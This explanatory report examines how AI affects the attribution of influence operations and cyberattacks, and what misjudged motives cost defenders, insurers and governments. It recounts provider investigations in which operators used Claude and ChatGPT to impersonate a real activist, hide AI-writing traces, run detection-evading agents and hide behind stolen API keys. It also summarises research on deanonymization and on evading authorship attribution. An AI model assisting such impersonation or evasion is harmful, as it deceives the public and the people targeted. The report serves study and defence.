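Until recently, the people behind a persona had to write its words themselves. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can now write them in almost any language and in as many voices as the operators want. This makes it harder for readers to notice that a persona is fake and for outsiders to trace the operator, although the companies that supply the AI sometimes find tracing much easier. The difficulty of inferring the motive has changed least, because somebody still has to choose the targets and decide what to do with the results.

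### Spotting a fake persona

Mistakes in a persona's supposed native language used to be a good reason to doubt it, as with Guccifer 2.0's poor Romanian. AI models rarely make such mistakes. Anthropic describes an operator who wrote to Claude in Chinese, knew no Arabic, and tried to recruit people in Syria to inform on fighters there who were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from western China. Claude drafted the messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The operator also had it play an Arabic-speaking expert and check the messages for mistakes in dialect and military terms. A few years ago, the operator would have needed a fluent Arabic speaker to do this.

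Some operators deliberately remove language clues. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, very likely Russian, that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The operators gave their instructions in Russian, asked for social media comments mostly in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian.

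The operators were less careful with text that OpenAI's models did not write. An article on the institute's website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and Germans call the alliance the traffic-light coalition after its parties' colours. A Telegram channel that one of the operators managed posed as American but promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

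The institute's invented background was also easy to check with a search engine, however fluent the comments were. Its website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI found that the operators had copied 34 of 36 articles credited to its supposed experts from elsewhere. They had put an article on migration under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry.

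Other operators put more work into a persona's past. Anthropic found that the Turkish-run platform for manipulating Malaysian elections had its fake X accounts behave like ordinary users for a warm-up period before it used them. In another case, people linked to the Mujahedeen-e-Khalq, the exiled Iranian opposition group, had an AI agent built on Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know. Unlike a newly invented persona, a copy of a real person has a history that readers can verify.

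Experiments suggest that people are poor at noticing AI participants in ordinary conversation. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) compared real Reddit discussions with ones written by language models. Participants failed to identify the human discussion 39% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Llama 3 70B, a model anyone can download, fooled them more often than OpenAI's GPT-4o, and longer conversations were no easier to judge. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), participants could not reliably tell which discussions included AI members.

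People did better in *A Turing Test for "Localness"* (2025), where they chatted with a partner about a particular place and recognised AI partners fairly accurately, even when they were not locals. Asking about a neighbourhood may therefore be a useful substitute for testing someone's Romanian. However, the models tested are now more than a year and a half old, and a newer one with web search would probably give better answers.

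Software is much better than people at recognising AI prose. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading AI models one document at a time from a collection of 36,427 and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the documents written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 written by people. GPT-4o, from 2024, did little better than guessing on a smaller sample.

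These results apply less well to personas. The documents averaged about 750 words, far more than a typical social media post. The best models also recognised only about 80% of documents in which a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written or polished the prose, and many operators work this way.

AI prose is also weak evidence of a fake persona, because real people use AI too. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI produced 31% of the text on reasonably good web pages in August 2026. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 accounts discussing an election are fake, and that all 50 use AI, along with 30% of the 950 real users. A perfect detector of AI text would flag 335 accounts, and only 15% of them would be fake.

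Investigators can look for coordination, such as the French advertising agency's near-simultaneous articles, instead of judging each account by its prose. But AI may weaken this clue as well. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) forecasts that operators will use swarms of AI agents that work together and adapt to the people around them. The Max Planck Society's summary, *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, identifies the main danger as false consensus, where people change their views because everybody else seems to agree.

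The paper is a warning about what may happen, and in a 2025 draft Schroeder and colleagues described the eventual impact as "not predetermined". Some of what they forecast already exists. The Mujahedeen-e-Khalq operators shared an AI agent that kept lists of banned words and instructions for avoiding detection, and could produce content without a person directing each session. But most of the influence content that Anthropic found drew little or no response from real people.

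According to idw's *The next generation of disinformation* (2026), the paper's proposed defences include looking for statistically unlikely coordination and sharing the evidence through an "AI Influence Observatory". Looking for coordination could catch a swarm even if its individual posts are flawless. It could also catch real campaigners who agree to post the same message on the same day, so investigators would still need to check whether the accounts belong to real people.

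Readers now have little chance of telling from one short post whether its author is a real person, but investigators who can examine a whole network of accounts still have a good chance of exposing it. None of these experiments tested the personas that matter most, which use current models and write short posts over several months.

### Finding the operator

Investigators have long tried to identify anonymous writers by their style, such as their punctuation and favourite words. AI rewriting removes much of that style. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained a program to recognise each author from their blogs, work e-mails or news articles, all written before AI writing tools. They then had a small AI model rewrite other texts by the same people to make them clearer and more professional, and tested the program again on the rewritten versions.

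| Type of writing | Possible authors | Correct before rewriting | Correct after rewriting | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15% | 2% |
| Work e-mail | 20 | 71% | 19% | 5% |
| News articles | 25 | 71% | 70% | 4% |

Rewriting by commercial models from OpenAI and Google caused similar losses in the accuracy of identifying authors of blogs and e-mail. Most of the loss remained when the AI was told to preserve the author's voice, but the loss was much smaller when the AI corrected only grammar and spelling. In a group of 20 bloggers, the program could identify everyone from eight original posts each, but its accuracy on rewritten posts levelled off at about 50% as more text was added.

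News was different because each journalist covered one subject, which the program could still recognise. AI rewriting hides writing style much better than subject matter.

Language models can also use subject matter to identify people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent with web access on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers knew who these users were because they had linked to their LinkedIn pages. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers from the profiles, the agent correctly named 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user.

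The researchers then built a larger system that works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises what each account has revealed about its owner, such as job, city and interests.
2. A search program finds the accounts with the most similar summaries.
3. A stronger language model compares the best candidates and picks one, or none.
4. The system estimates its confidence and discards doubtful matches.

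When the researchers required 99% of the system's matches to be right, it connected 45.1% of 987 LinkedIn profiles to the correct account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. An older method without language models connected 0.1%. Another test more closely resembled an operator dropping one persona and starting another. The researchers split Reddit users' comments into two periods at least a year apart, and the full system matched about a third of the users across the two periods at the same 99% standard.

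Lermen and colleagues tested real people, though, whose jobs and interests tend to stay the same from one account to the next. They also point out that people who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to identify than most. An AI-generated persona has an invented biography, so the system might find no match, or it might find an innocent person who resembles the persona. The system would probably work best on a careless operator who reveals the same personal details through several personas.

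Desai and colleagues tested whether a model could name a writer from one text without searching the web. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 confidential reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. It also identified 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of those by users who had not posted there. It succeeds mainly with people whose writing was probably in its training data, and few intelligence officers will have published such writing under their own names. For AI-written reviews, the tested models named the person behind the review only 1–4% of the time.

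Investigators might instead find out which company's AI wrote a text and ask that company for its records. Desai and colleagues tested how well detectors could identify the company, using texts from 34 models by 11 developers. Three of the detectors chose the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the best result for the other eight developers was 35%.

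These detectors wrongly attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models that anyone can download, to Claude. Desai and colleagues think this may be because the developers trained both models on Claude's output. Such errors could send an investigator to Anthropic, which would have no record of the conversations that produced the texts. An operator can also disguise the source deliberately. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting can break the link between a text and its model.

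AI could also help an operator frame somebody else by copying that person's style. Impostors were copying styles by hand long before AI. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife during a world cruise, then sent e-mails in her name for almost three years, imitating her frequent semicolons. Forensic linguists noticed that she had used semicolons in a different grammatical role than he did. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) tested whether AI would do better. They gave GPT-4o samples of real people's e-mails, text messages or tweets and told it to rewrite another person's text in the same style. The imitations generally failed to get past six established authorship verification methods. Some of those methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people.

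Desai and colleagues got better imitations from Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than GPT-4o. They gave it only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, and had it write two comments in that user's style. They then asked the same model who had written each comment. For 45% of the 166 users whom it knew well and could identify from their real comments, it named the target as the author of at least one imitation. This test is easy because the same model wrote and judged the imitations, but a false flag may not need to pass a harder one. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) warns that an imitation that fails an authorship test may still deceive human readers, and newspapers may publish a forged message before a linguist has examined it.

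#### What AI companies can see

An AI company can see the operator's instructions as well as the finished text, and operators who hide their language in public often reveal it in those instructions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who drafted e-mails as staff of a Hong Kong consulting firm. They wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese, which is used in mainland China, while people in Hong Kong usually write Traditional Chinese. They were also mostly active during mainland office hours.

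Anthropic found three Iranian operators who used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get around its ban on access from Iran. They repeatedly told Claude where they were and which state institutions they worked for. Anthropic checked these statements against public sources and the official branding on documents the operators produced. Their posts would have looked to readers like the work of foreign writers or ordinary citizens.

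Stolen access makes such records less useful. An API key is a secret code that lets a customer's software use an AI service and lets the provider bill the customer. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacker, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, scanned public software for keys that customers had carelessly left in it. The hacker then attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, and switched between keys so that the requests blended in with the real owners' requests. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

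Anthropic describes stolen keys as useful "cover", because the provider's records attribute the activity to the owner. The contents of the requests can still reveal the user's language and targets. But an investigator who received only the owner's name would suspect a victim, and an attacker could frame somebody by stealing their key.

Providers also miss operations that outsiders find. Anthropic investigated the Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic, which it calls GTG-04001, after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The operator had told Claude to remove formatting habits that might make the station's news look AI-written, and most of it read like the work of a local journalist. The station's funding was a better clue to the operator than its prose. All Eyes on Wagner had already reported that Wagner created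 and funded the station in 2017, and it independently confirmed who was involved.

Even good records may not show how everyone involved in an operation is connected. A handful of real people in Israel appear to have represented the International Burke Institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

Style is therefore much less useful to outsiders trying to find an operator, but providers now have a source of evidence that did not exist when Guccifer 2.0 was active. Nobody has published how often providers identify the right people or how many operators they miss, so it is unclear whether investigators as a whole are better or worse off.

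### Establishing the motive

An attacker's skill used to be indirect evidence of motive. An operation that needed a large, expert team suggested that a government was behind it, and so that the motive was espionage or sabotage. Anthropic argued in September 2026 that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an attack. It now sees intent as the main difference between states and other attackers, since both can use the same AI.

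Its clearest example is GTG-50029, one person who targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. Claude helped the hacker develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software that runs many websites, and the attack worked against at least four victims. The hacker also broke into a platform for managing political campaigns and took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions.

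AI can greatly weaken skill as evidence of a state attacker. Suppose an investigator puts the chance of a state attacker at 10% before considering skill. Suppose also that 60% of state operations reach the level of skill seen in the attack, but only 3% of independent hacktivists do. The likelihood ratio is 20, and the chance of a state attacker rises to 69%. If AI lets 30% of hacktivists reach the same level, the ratio falls to 2 and the chance rises only to 18%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

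Investigators would also have to stop treating a sudden jump in a hacktivist group's ability as a sign that a government has taken it over, because the group may instead have started using better AI.

Patience may remain a better sign than skill that an attacker works for a state. AI makes it easier to stay inside a network for a year, but it does not give a thief a reason to wait that long for the money.

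The targets still show whom the attacker opposed. The victims of GTG-50029 were political organisations and companies that served them, and the hacker built a search engine in which anyone could look up people affiliated with the targeted political movement by name. This fits hacktivism, and Anthropic mentions no ransom demand. However, a government hostile to that movement might have done the same, and the targets don't show whether somebody else was paying the hacker.

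If intent is the main difference between types of attacker, analysts will rely on it more when deciding who is responsible. That makes circular reasoning about motive and identity more likely.

Anthropic's investigation of a group in Changsha, China, shows that motive can be hard to infer even with access to the attackers' requests. At least two members were undergraduates, and one was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. Their AI agents searched for unknown flaws in security products, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Other agents collected material on foreign militaries and governments. Anthropic calls the work espionage, but all of the group's hands-on break-ins targeted victims inside China, which is odd for foreign spying. The members may have been working for the state, hoping to sell what they found, or building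 a portfolio for employers.

#### When operators explain themselves to the AI

An operator may have to explain a task to get help with it, and the explanation can reveal the purpose. In mid-October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised China's treatment of people in Inner Mongolia and would soon become prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI linked the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement.

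The user had ChatGPT edit other reports on what they called "cyber special operations". The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI looked for signs of the activity on the open internet.

| What the user's reports described | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| A campaign against Takaichi with its own hashtags | One of the hashtags on several sites from late October, with memes on the planned themes |
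| A website exposing personal details of more than 20 dissidents, under the name "pro-Japan exhibition hall" | A site with exactly that name in its logo, which OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence network in 2024 |
| False news that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with a fake obituary and gravestone | An October 2023 Voice of America report of such posts, and an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" |
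| False complaints that led X to restrict the account of another critic, Hui Bo | A restriction on the account, but no confirmation of who had complained or whether the complaints caused it |

A document like this is better evidence of motive than a manifesto, because the user wanted help with the wording and had no obvious reason to mislead ChatGPT about the aim. Like the Social Design Agency's files, the reports are weaker evidence of results. OpenAI found that the Takaichi campaign's most popular video on one YouTube channel had four views.

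Instructions to an AI can also reveal a motive that contradicts the public one. Anthropic banned an account behind a fake human-rights organisation that had copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The operator wrote testimony for two speakers to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses on Sudan. Neither speech was to mention the United Arab Emirates, whose conduct in Sudan UN experts had criticised. A file of standing instructions gave the actual aim as "to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally" and named senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic has high confidence in the link to government officials, but it could not confirm that anyone delivered the speeches.

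A commercial motive can be visible in the same way. OpenAI banned accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could sell to clients, such as running social media accounts and placing paid articles in French-language media. Another request concerned what looked like a proposal for an election interference team in Africa. The most expensive of these projects had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. Rybar's posts praise Russia and criticise Ukraine, so a reader might take its writers for committed nationalists. They may believe what they write and also want to be paid for it.

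In Kenya, Anthropic found one user producing batches of 50 posts, written as if by ordinary citizens, that praised the energy minister. The user applied the same template to advertisements for shops. As with Newstop Africa, this mix of political and commercial work suggests a paid contractor, and Anthropic could not identify the client.

Even the content that operators request can mislead analysts about motive. Anthropic linked an account that generated posts for both supporters and opponents of Iran's government to S2T, which appears to be a commercial surveillance company. A 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described an S2T brochure offering fake accounts that could get into private chat groups and help to hack their members. Anthropic suggests that the posts may have been meant to make such accounts look trustworthy, although it found no evidence that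 anyone had used them this way. If so, the posts had no political purpose, even though an analyst who saw both sets might conclude that somebody wanted to divide Iranians.

#### The limits of provider records

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, which leaves no record with its developer. The "cyber special operations" reports mentioned local copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI learned about that part of the work only because the user also asked ChatGPT to help edit the reports, which a more disciplined user would have done on a local model.

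Providers also see only part of an operation. Anthropic says it can't see what happens after the content goes live, so it relies on public research and information from other companies for that. Social media platforms see the posts but not the instructions used to generate them. Combining the posts and instructions would give better evidence of motive, and OpenAI and Anthropic already share some of what they find. The Kenyan case began with a tip from OpenAI about a user who had returned to its service after an earlier ban.

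Outsiders cannot check most of this. They can look up the websites and posts that companies list, and OpenAI's table of matches above rests largely on public material. But they cannot read the complete conversations to see whether a quoted instruction was typical or whether the company left out evidence for a different conclusion, so even findings stated with high confidence remain the company's own assessments. The companies also have an interest in appearing vigilant, and Anthropic notes that it chose its cases because they were notable, not typical.

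AI has therefore made skill useless as a clue to motive, but it does little to hide which targets operators choose or how they use the results. When operators confide in a commercial model, its provider may know their aims better than any investigator could have in 2016. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from cases selected by two companies, in which somebody revealed too much. No published experiment has tested whether investigators infer motives less accurately when AI writes the persona's words.

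## What goes wrong when a motive is misread?

Security teams use judgements of an attacker's motive to choose what to do first, insurers to decide whether to pay, governments to decide whether to retaliate, and the public to decide whom to believe. Any of them can accept a false motive or dismiss the real one as a disguise, and the two errors rarely do equal harm.

### Responding to a break-in

A team that thinks it faces extortion focuses on getting the business running again. It restores files from backups, changes the passwords it knows the intruders used, and decides whether to negotiate. A team that thinks it faces spies first looks for every way the intruders could get back into the network, because spies will return if they still have one.

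In the Chaos case, a team that believed the ransom e-mails would have had no files to restore and might have left the intruders' remote-access tools in place. Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, told Cybersecurity Dive that a ransomware disguise can "slow attribution" and "complicate response", but Rapid7 does not report that the disguise delayed this victim.

Mistaking a ransomware gang for spies can also be harmful. Defenders who suspect spies often watch them quietly for a while so that they can close every entrance at once, and a ransomware gang may use that time to lock the files. State hackers can pose the same risk. According to The Record's *Iranian government hackers using Chaos ransomware as cover, researchers say*, the FBI has seen Iranian hackers work with partners of three ransomware gangs and take a share of the ransoms.

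Suppose a company receives a ransom note and can either restore its systems at once or first spend a week hunting for hidden access. In this invented example, ordinary recovery costs $2 million, and the hunt adds $1 million in specialists' fees and lost business. Spies who keep their access will steal designs worth $20 million over the next year. The hunt finds the access four times out of five, which cuts the expected loss from spies to $4 million.

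| Response | Intruders are criminals | Intruders are spies |
|---|---|---|
| Restore at once | $2 million | $22 million |
| Hunt first | $3 million | $7 million |

Hunting for spies first wastes $1 million if there are none, but restoring at once costs $15 million more than hunting first if there are. If p is the chance that the intruders are spies, the expected loss in millions is 2 + 20p for restoring at once and 3 + 4p for hunting first. The two are equal when p is 6.25%, so the company should hunt first whenever the chance is higher than that.

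The next table applies this to the probabilities from the earlier example about missing encryption and a suspicious certificate.

| Evidence so far | Chance of spies | Expected loss, restoring at once | Expected loss, hunting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | $2.6 million | $3.1 million |
| No encryption | 6.5% | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| No encryption, and a certificate that criminals can buy | 26% | $7.2 million | $4.0 million |
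| No encryption, and a certificate that criminals rarely have | 78% | $17.6 million | $6.1 million |

The company should hunt whether the probability is 26% or 78%, so it does not need to know who else could have bought the certificate. Knowing this matters far more to a foreign ministry, which could hardly accuse a government on a 26% chance.

The threshold depends on how much the victim could lose. If the designs were worth only $2 million, restoring at once would cost $600,000 more than hunting when spies were in the network, and the hunt would be worthwhile only if the chance of spies exceeded 62.5%. The example assumes that criminals leave nothing behind, but many keep or sell a way back in, so some hunting makes sense whatever the motive.

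### Insurance

Insurers have long refused to cover war because they cannot estimate its risks well enough to set a price. Some of them argued that the same exclusion applied to NotPetya, a Russian attack disguised as ransomware.

The largest known dispute involved Merck, an American pharmaceutical company that NotPetya reached through a server in its Ukrainian office. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the malware infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck had property insurance against "all risks", but the policies excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. Most of the insurers refused to pay because of this exclusion. By the time of the appeal, eight of them were still contesting $699,475,000.

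The insurers' consultant, Kroll, concluded with high confidence that people working for or on behalf of Russia were very likely behind the attack, which Merck disputed. The insurers then had to show that the attack was "hostile". They argued that the word covers any government action that reflects ill will or a desire to harm. On that reading, whether Merck got its money would depend on the attacker's motive.

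The trial judge rejected the argument in December 2021, reasoning that insurers knew governments carried out cyberattacks but had kept their old wording, so Merck could reasonably expect the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare. The appeal judges agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion "requires the involvement of military action" and does not cover every government action motivated by ill will.

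In older cases, one court applied an insurance policy's war exclusion to a milk plant near Saigon that burned down after an aircraft dropped a flare, because the flare was part of a military operation. Another court refused to apply a war exclusion to an airliner that hijackers blew up.

Neither New Jersey court decided who launched NotPetya, because the answer would not have changed the result. The state's Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to hear the case, but Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reports that Merck and the insurers settled just before oral argument. Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) adds that the terms are confidential.

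The snack company Mondelez had a similar dispute with the insurer Zurich. *International Law and Insurance Litigation* (Transnational Litigation Blog) reports that Zurich cited war and terrorism exclusions to refuse more than $100 million in claims. *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close* (Wood, 2022) reports that they settled on 27 October 2022, the day their two-week trial was due to close. No court ruled on whether Zurich was right.

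#### The Lloyd's clauses

Insurers responded by writing clauses that explicitly mention cyberattacks. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has required such clauses in cyber policies since March 2023. The policies must at least exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or its ability to function, and set out how the insurer and the customer will attribute an attack.

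The Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2021), a model clause that its members could adopt, relied mainly on whether the government of the country containing the affected computers blamed another state. Until it did, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference that another state was responsible, and pay nothing. If the government took too long or stayed silent, the insurer had to prove that state's responsibility with other evidence.

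Under this clause, a government that kept quiet to protect its intelligence sources could delay a private company's payment. A company with offices in several countries might have to wait for several governments. If the clause had applied to NotPetya, the wait could have lasted into 2018, when the US and British governments blamed Russia.

The Lloyd's Market Association's revised clause, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023), dropped the freeze on payment. It requires the insurer and the customer to consider "objectively reasonable evidence", which may include a government's attribution.

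Both clauses require proof that a state was responsible, and the attack must also be connected with a war or seriously harm a country. A spy service that locked one shipping agent's computers in peacetime would therefore not normally trigger either. But Lloyd's' *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) also allows clauses that exclude every state-backed attack, in war or peace. Under such a clause, Norlund Freight could claim for its 400 locked computers if Tomas was an ordinary thief, but not if a foreign colonel had hired him. Norlund would then have a financial reason to believe the ransom note, and its insurer would have a financial reason to doubt it.

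Lloyd's is concerned about state-backed attacks partly because it thinks states may attack to disrupt other states, which may produce claims from many customers at once. But it is the number of claims that would ruin an insurer, and a criminal's malware can also spread out of control. Lloyd's accepts that such risks do not come only from states, and that not every state-backed attack carries them.

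The new insurance clauses are largely untested in court, according to *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The firm calls a group's open allegiance to a state, such as Handala's, a useful indicator of who is responsible, though not proof. Such an inference can be wrong. In June 2023, an insurer could have cited a security company's claim that Anonymous Sudan was a Russian operation, but 16 months later the US charged two Sudanese brothers. Simmons & Simmons suggests that insurers may pay for the emergency response while reserving the right to refuse the rest of the claim, which would at least limit the harm if their first guess is wrong.

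The 2023 clause also excludes attacks carried out in "immediate preparation for a war". To apply it, an insurer may have to judge whether an attack was meant to prepare for war, which even intelligence agencies find difficult.

### Relations between states

An intruder who controls an administrator's account at a power company may be able to read the company's files and switch off its equipment. The technical traces can look the same whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare sabotage.

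In CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), American agencies judged with high confidence that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt essential services if a major crisis or war broke out. They relied mainly on how the intruders behaved:

- The victims were mostly in communications, energy, transport and water, including some in Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific.
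- The intruders took passwords and information about the network but little else. At one victim they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years, which would have kept their access current.
- They had been inside some networks for at least five years.
- They tried the manufacturers' default passwords on systems that control physical equipment. At one victim they reached a control system and were in a position to move to a second.

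A patient spy would also stay quiet and keep passwords up to date, so the strongest evidence of planned sabotage is the choice of victims and the interest in control systems, since a water company has few secrets worth waiting five years for. *Espionage or War Preparation?* (Burton, 2026), a review of official documents, also concludes that identical access served different purposes and that the choice of victims was the best evidence of intent. Phone companies are more ambiguous because their networks are valuable to both spies and saboteurs. Burton notes that in August 2025, agencies from 13 countries warned that intrusions into telecommunications networks could let Chinese intelligence track people around the world.

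#### China's answer

In *Volt Typhoon* (2024), China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center rejected the American account of the hacking group. Its analysts took 29 malware samples that Microsoft and Western governments had published and found 13 of them in a public database. All 13 were linked to one or more of five internet addresses, which also appeared in a security company's report on the ransomware gang Dark Power. The center concluded that Volt Typhoon was more likely a criminal group. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson then called it a ransomware organisation with no state backing, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

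The shared addresses are weak evidence because all sorts of software contact them, and the center's own search linked them to many other attacks. The center's conclusion also doesn't explain the intruders' behaviour, because a ransomware gang that spent five years inside a network would normally have demanded a ransom. The center also cited work by the security company Trellix. The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research* reports that John Fokker, who heads Trellix's threat intelligence, replied that the company's research did not support any connection between Dark Power and Volt Typhoon.

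Chinese officials apparently gave a different account in private. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a secret meeting in December 2024. Their remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. According to SecurityWeek, the Americans concluded that the intrusions were meant to scare the United States out of getting involved over Taiwan.

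If the newspaper's anonymous sources are right, the remarks are fairly good evidence of who was responsible but weaker evidence of the original motive. Intrusions can only frighten a government that knows about them, and these intruders had worked hard to stay hidden. China may have wanted the access for use in a war and seen its value as a threat only after the Americans found the intrusions.

#### The cybersecurity dilemma

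In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan describes how uncertainty about an intruder's motive can make both sides less safe. Sabotage can take months or years to prepare, so a government that might want the option has to break in long before any crisis. Governments also break into rivals' networks for defensive reasons, for example to learn what attacks a rival is planning. A government that discovers an intruder may be unable to tell which purpose it has found, and may think it too dangerous to wait. If it breaks into the rival's networks in response, the rival faces the same problem, and each can end up more threatened even though neither wanted a conflict.

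The argument fits some intrusions better than others. Breaking into the servers of a foreign hacking unit has an obvious defensive use, while breaking into a small town's water supplier does not. But a government may want the ability to cut off the water in a war without having decided to start one. The American judgement about Volt Typhoon is about this kind of conditional intent, which is hard to disprove because it is consistent with years without an attack.

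If the American agencies had mistaken saboteurs for spies, utilities might have protected their files but neglected their pumps. If the agencies have made the opposite mistake, the United States may treat ordinary espionage as a step towards war. That mistake matters much more to diplomats than to engineers, because a water company should remove the intruders either way.

#### Does the public demand certainty?

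Governments may find it easier to retaliate when voters support it. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes an experiment in which 2,025 people compared pairs of imaginary cyberattacks on the United States and chose whether to retaliate and against whom. For example, intelligence agencies might be 70% certain that China was responsible for one attack and 40% certain that Britain was responsible for the other. Support for retaliation fell as the government's certainty fell.

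Hedgecock and Sukin found in *Responding to uncertainty* that the certainty and timing of attribution matter, and that support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack. If voters pay little attention to the damage, they may not restrain a government that overreacts to an intrusion that harmed nobody.

Both experiments varied how sure the government was about who had attacked, but not how sure it was about why. They also asked people about imaginary attacks, and governments don't have to follow those opinions. The experiments don't show whether the public would forgive an intrusion that turned out to be spying.

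### Public debate

On 10 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. According to its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), one group posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills, while the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy.

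There is good evidence that the first group was Chinese. The users wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese, reached ChatGPT through VPNs, and had it edit internal work reports about running fake accounts. OpenAI judged that they probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. It also found their comments and pictures on X, posted by accounts that were probably fake. One request was for a comic strip about the prices power companies pay to guarantee future supply, based on a genuine regional newspaper article.

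There is less evidence of why they did it. OpenAI thinks such campaigns encourage distrust that could help China gain an advantage in AI, and points out that earlier Chinese campaigns had attacked Western companies that mine rare earths. But in their own reports, the users described the more modest aim of building believable accounts that would last. Complaining about electricity bills is a good way to seem like an ordinary American, so some posts may have been preparation for other work. The contractor may also have had no interest in data centres beyond its fee.

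Almost nobody responded to the posts. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, meaning it stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond the operators' own accounts.

OpenAI also has a stake, because it needs data centres to run its products and local opposition can delay their construction. It says it was a target, because accounts connected with the second group falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text written by ChatGPT. OpenAI connected them to the second group through reposts and because accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours.

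#### How exposure can hurt sincere opponents

Suppose that 2,000 residents object to a planned data centre and a foreign contractor adds 20 fake accounts, so about 1% of the apparent objectors are fake. The developer can truthfully tell a public hearing that foreign accounts have joined the campaign against the project. Listeners who do not know the numbers may discount the 2,000 residents as well, or stop asking whether electricity bills are rising. Who makes a complaint does not affect whether it is true, and the fake accounts in OpenAI's report linked to real news stories.

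Sincere campaigners also have no good way to answer such an accusation, because even if they prove that they live nearby, they cannot prove that no foreign post ever influenced them. Headlines about a major Chinese campaign could help the contractor, as exposure helped Russia's Social Design Agency.

OpenAI called the debate legitimate, acknowledged that people already had real worries about energy prices, and said it had found no sign that the posts had shifted opinion. People who repeat its findings may leave out those qualifications, just as news reports left out Rapid7's "moderate confidence".

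There are still good reasons to publish. OpenAI says it wants to help other companies, governments and the public recognise such operations, and other platforms can use the details to look for related accounts. Researchers learn what contractors are trying before any of it succeeds. Secrecy would not protect the campaigners for long, because the story could leak with less context and lead people to suspect that the company had hidden it.

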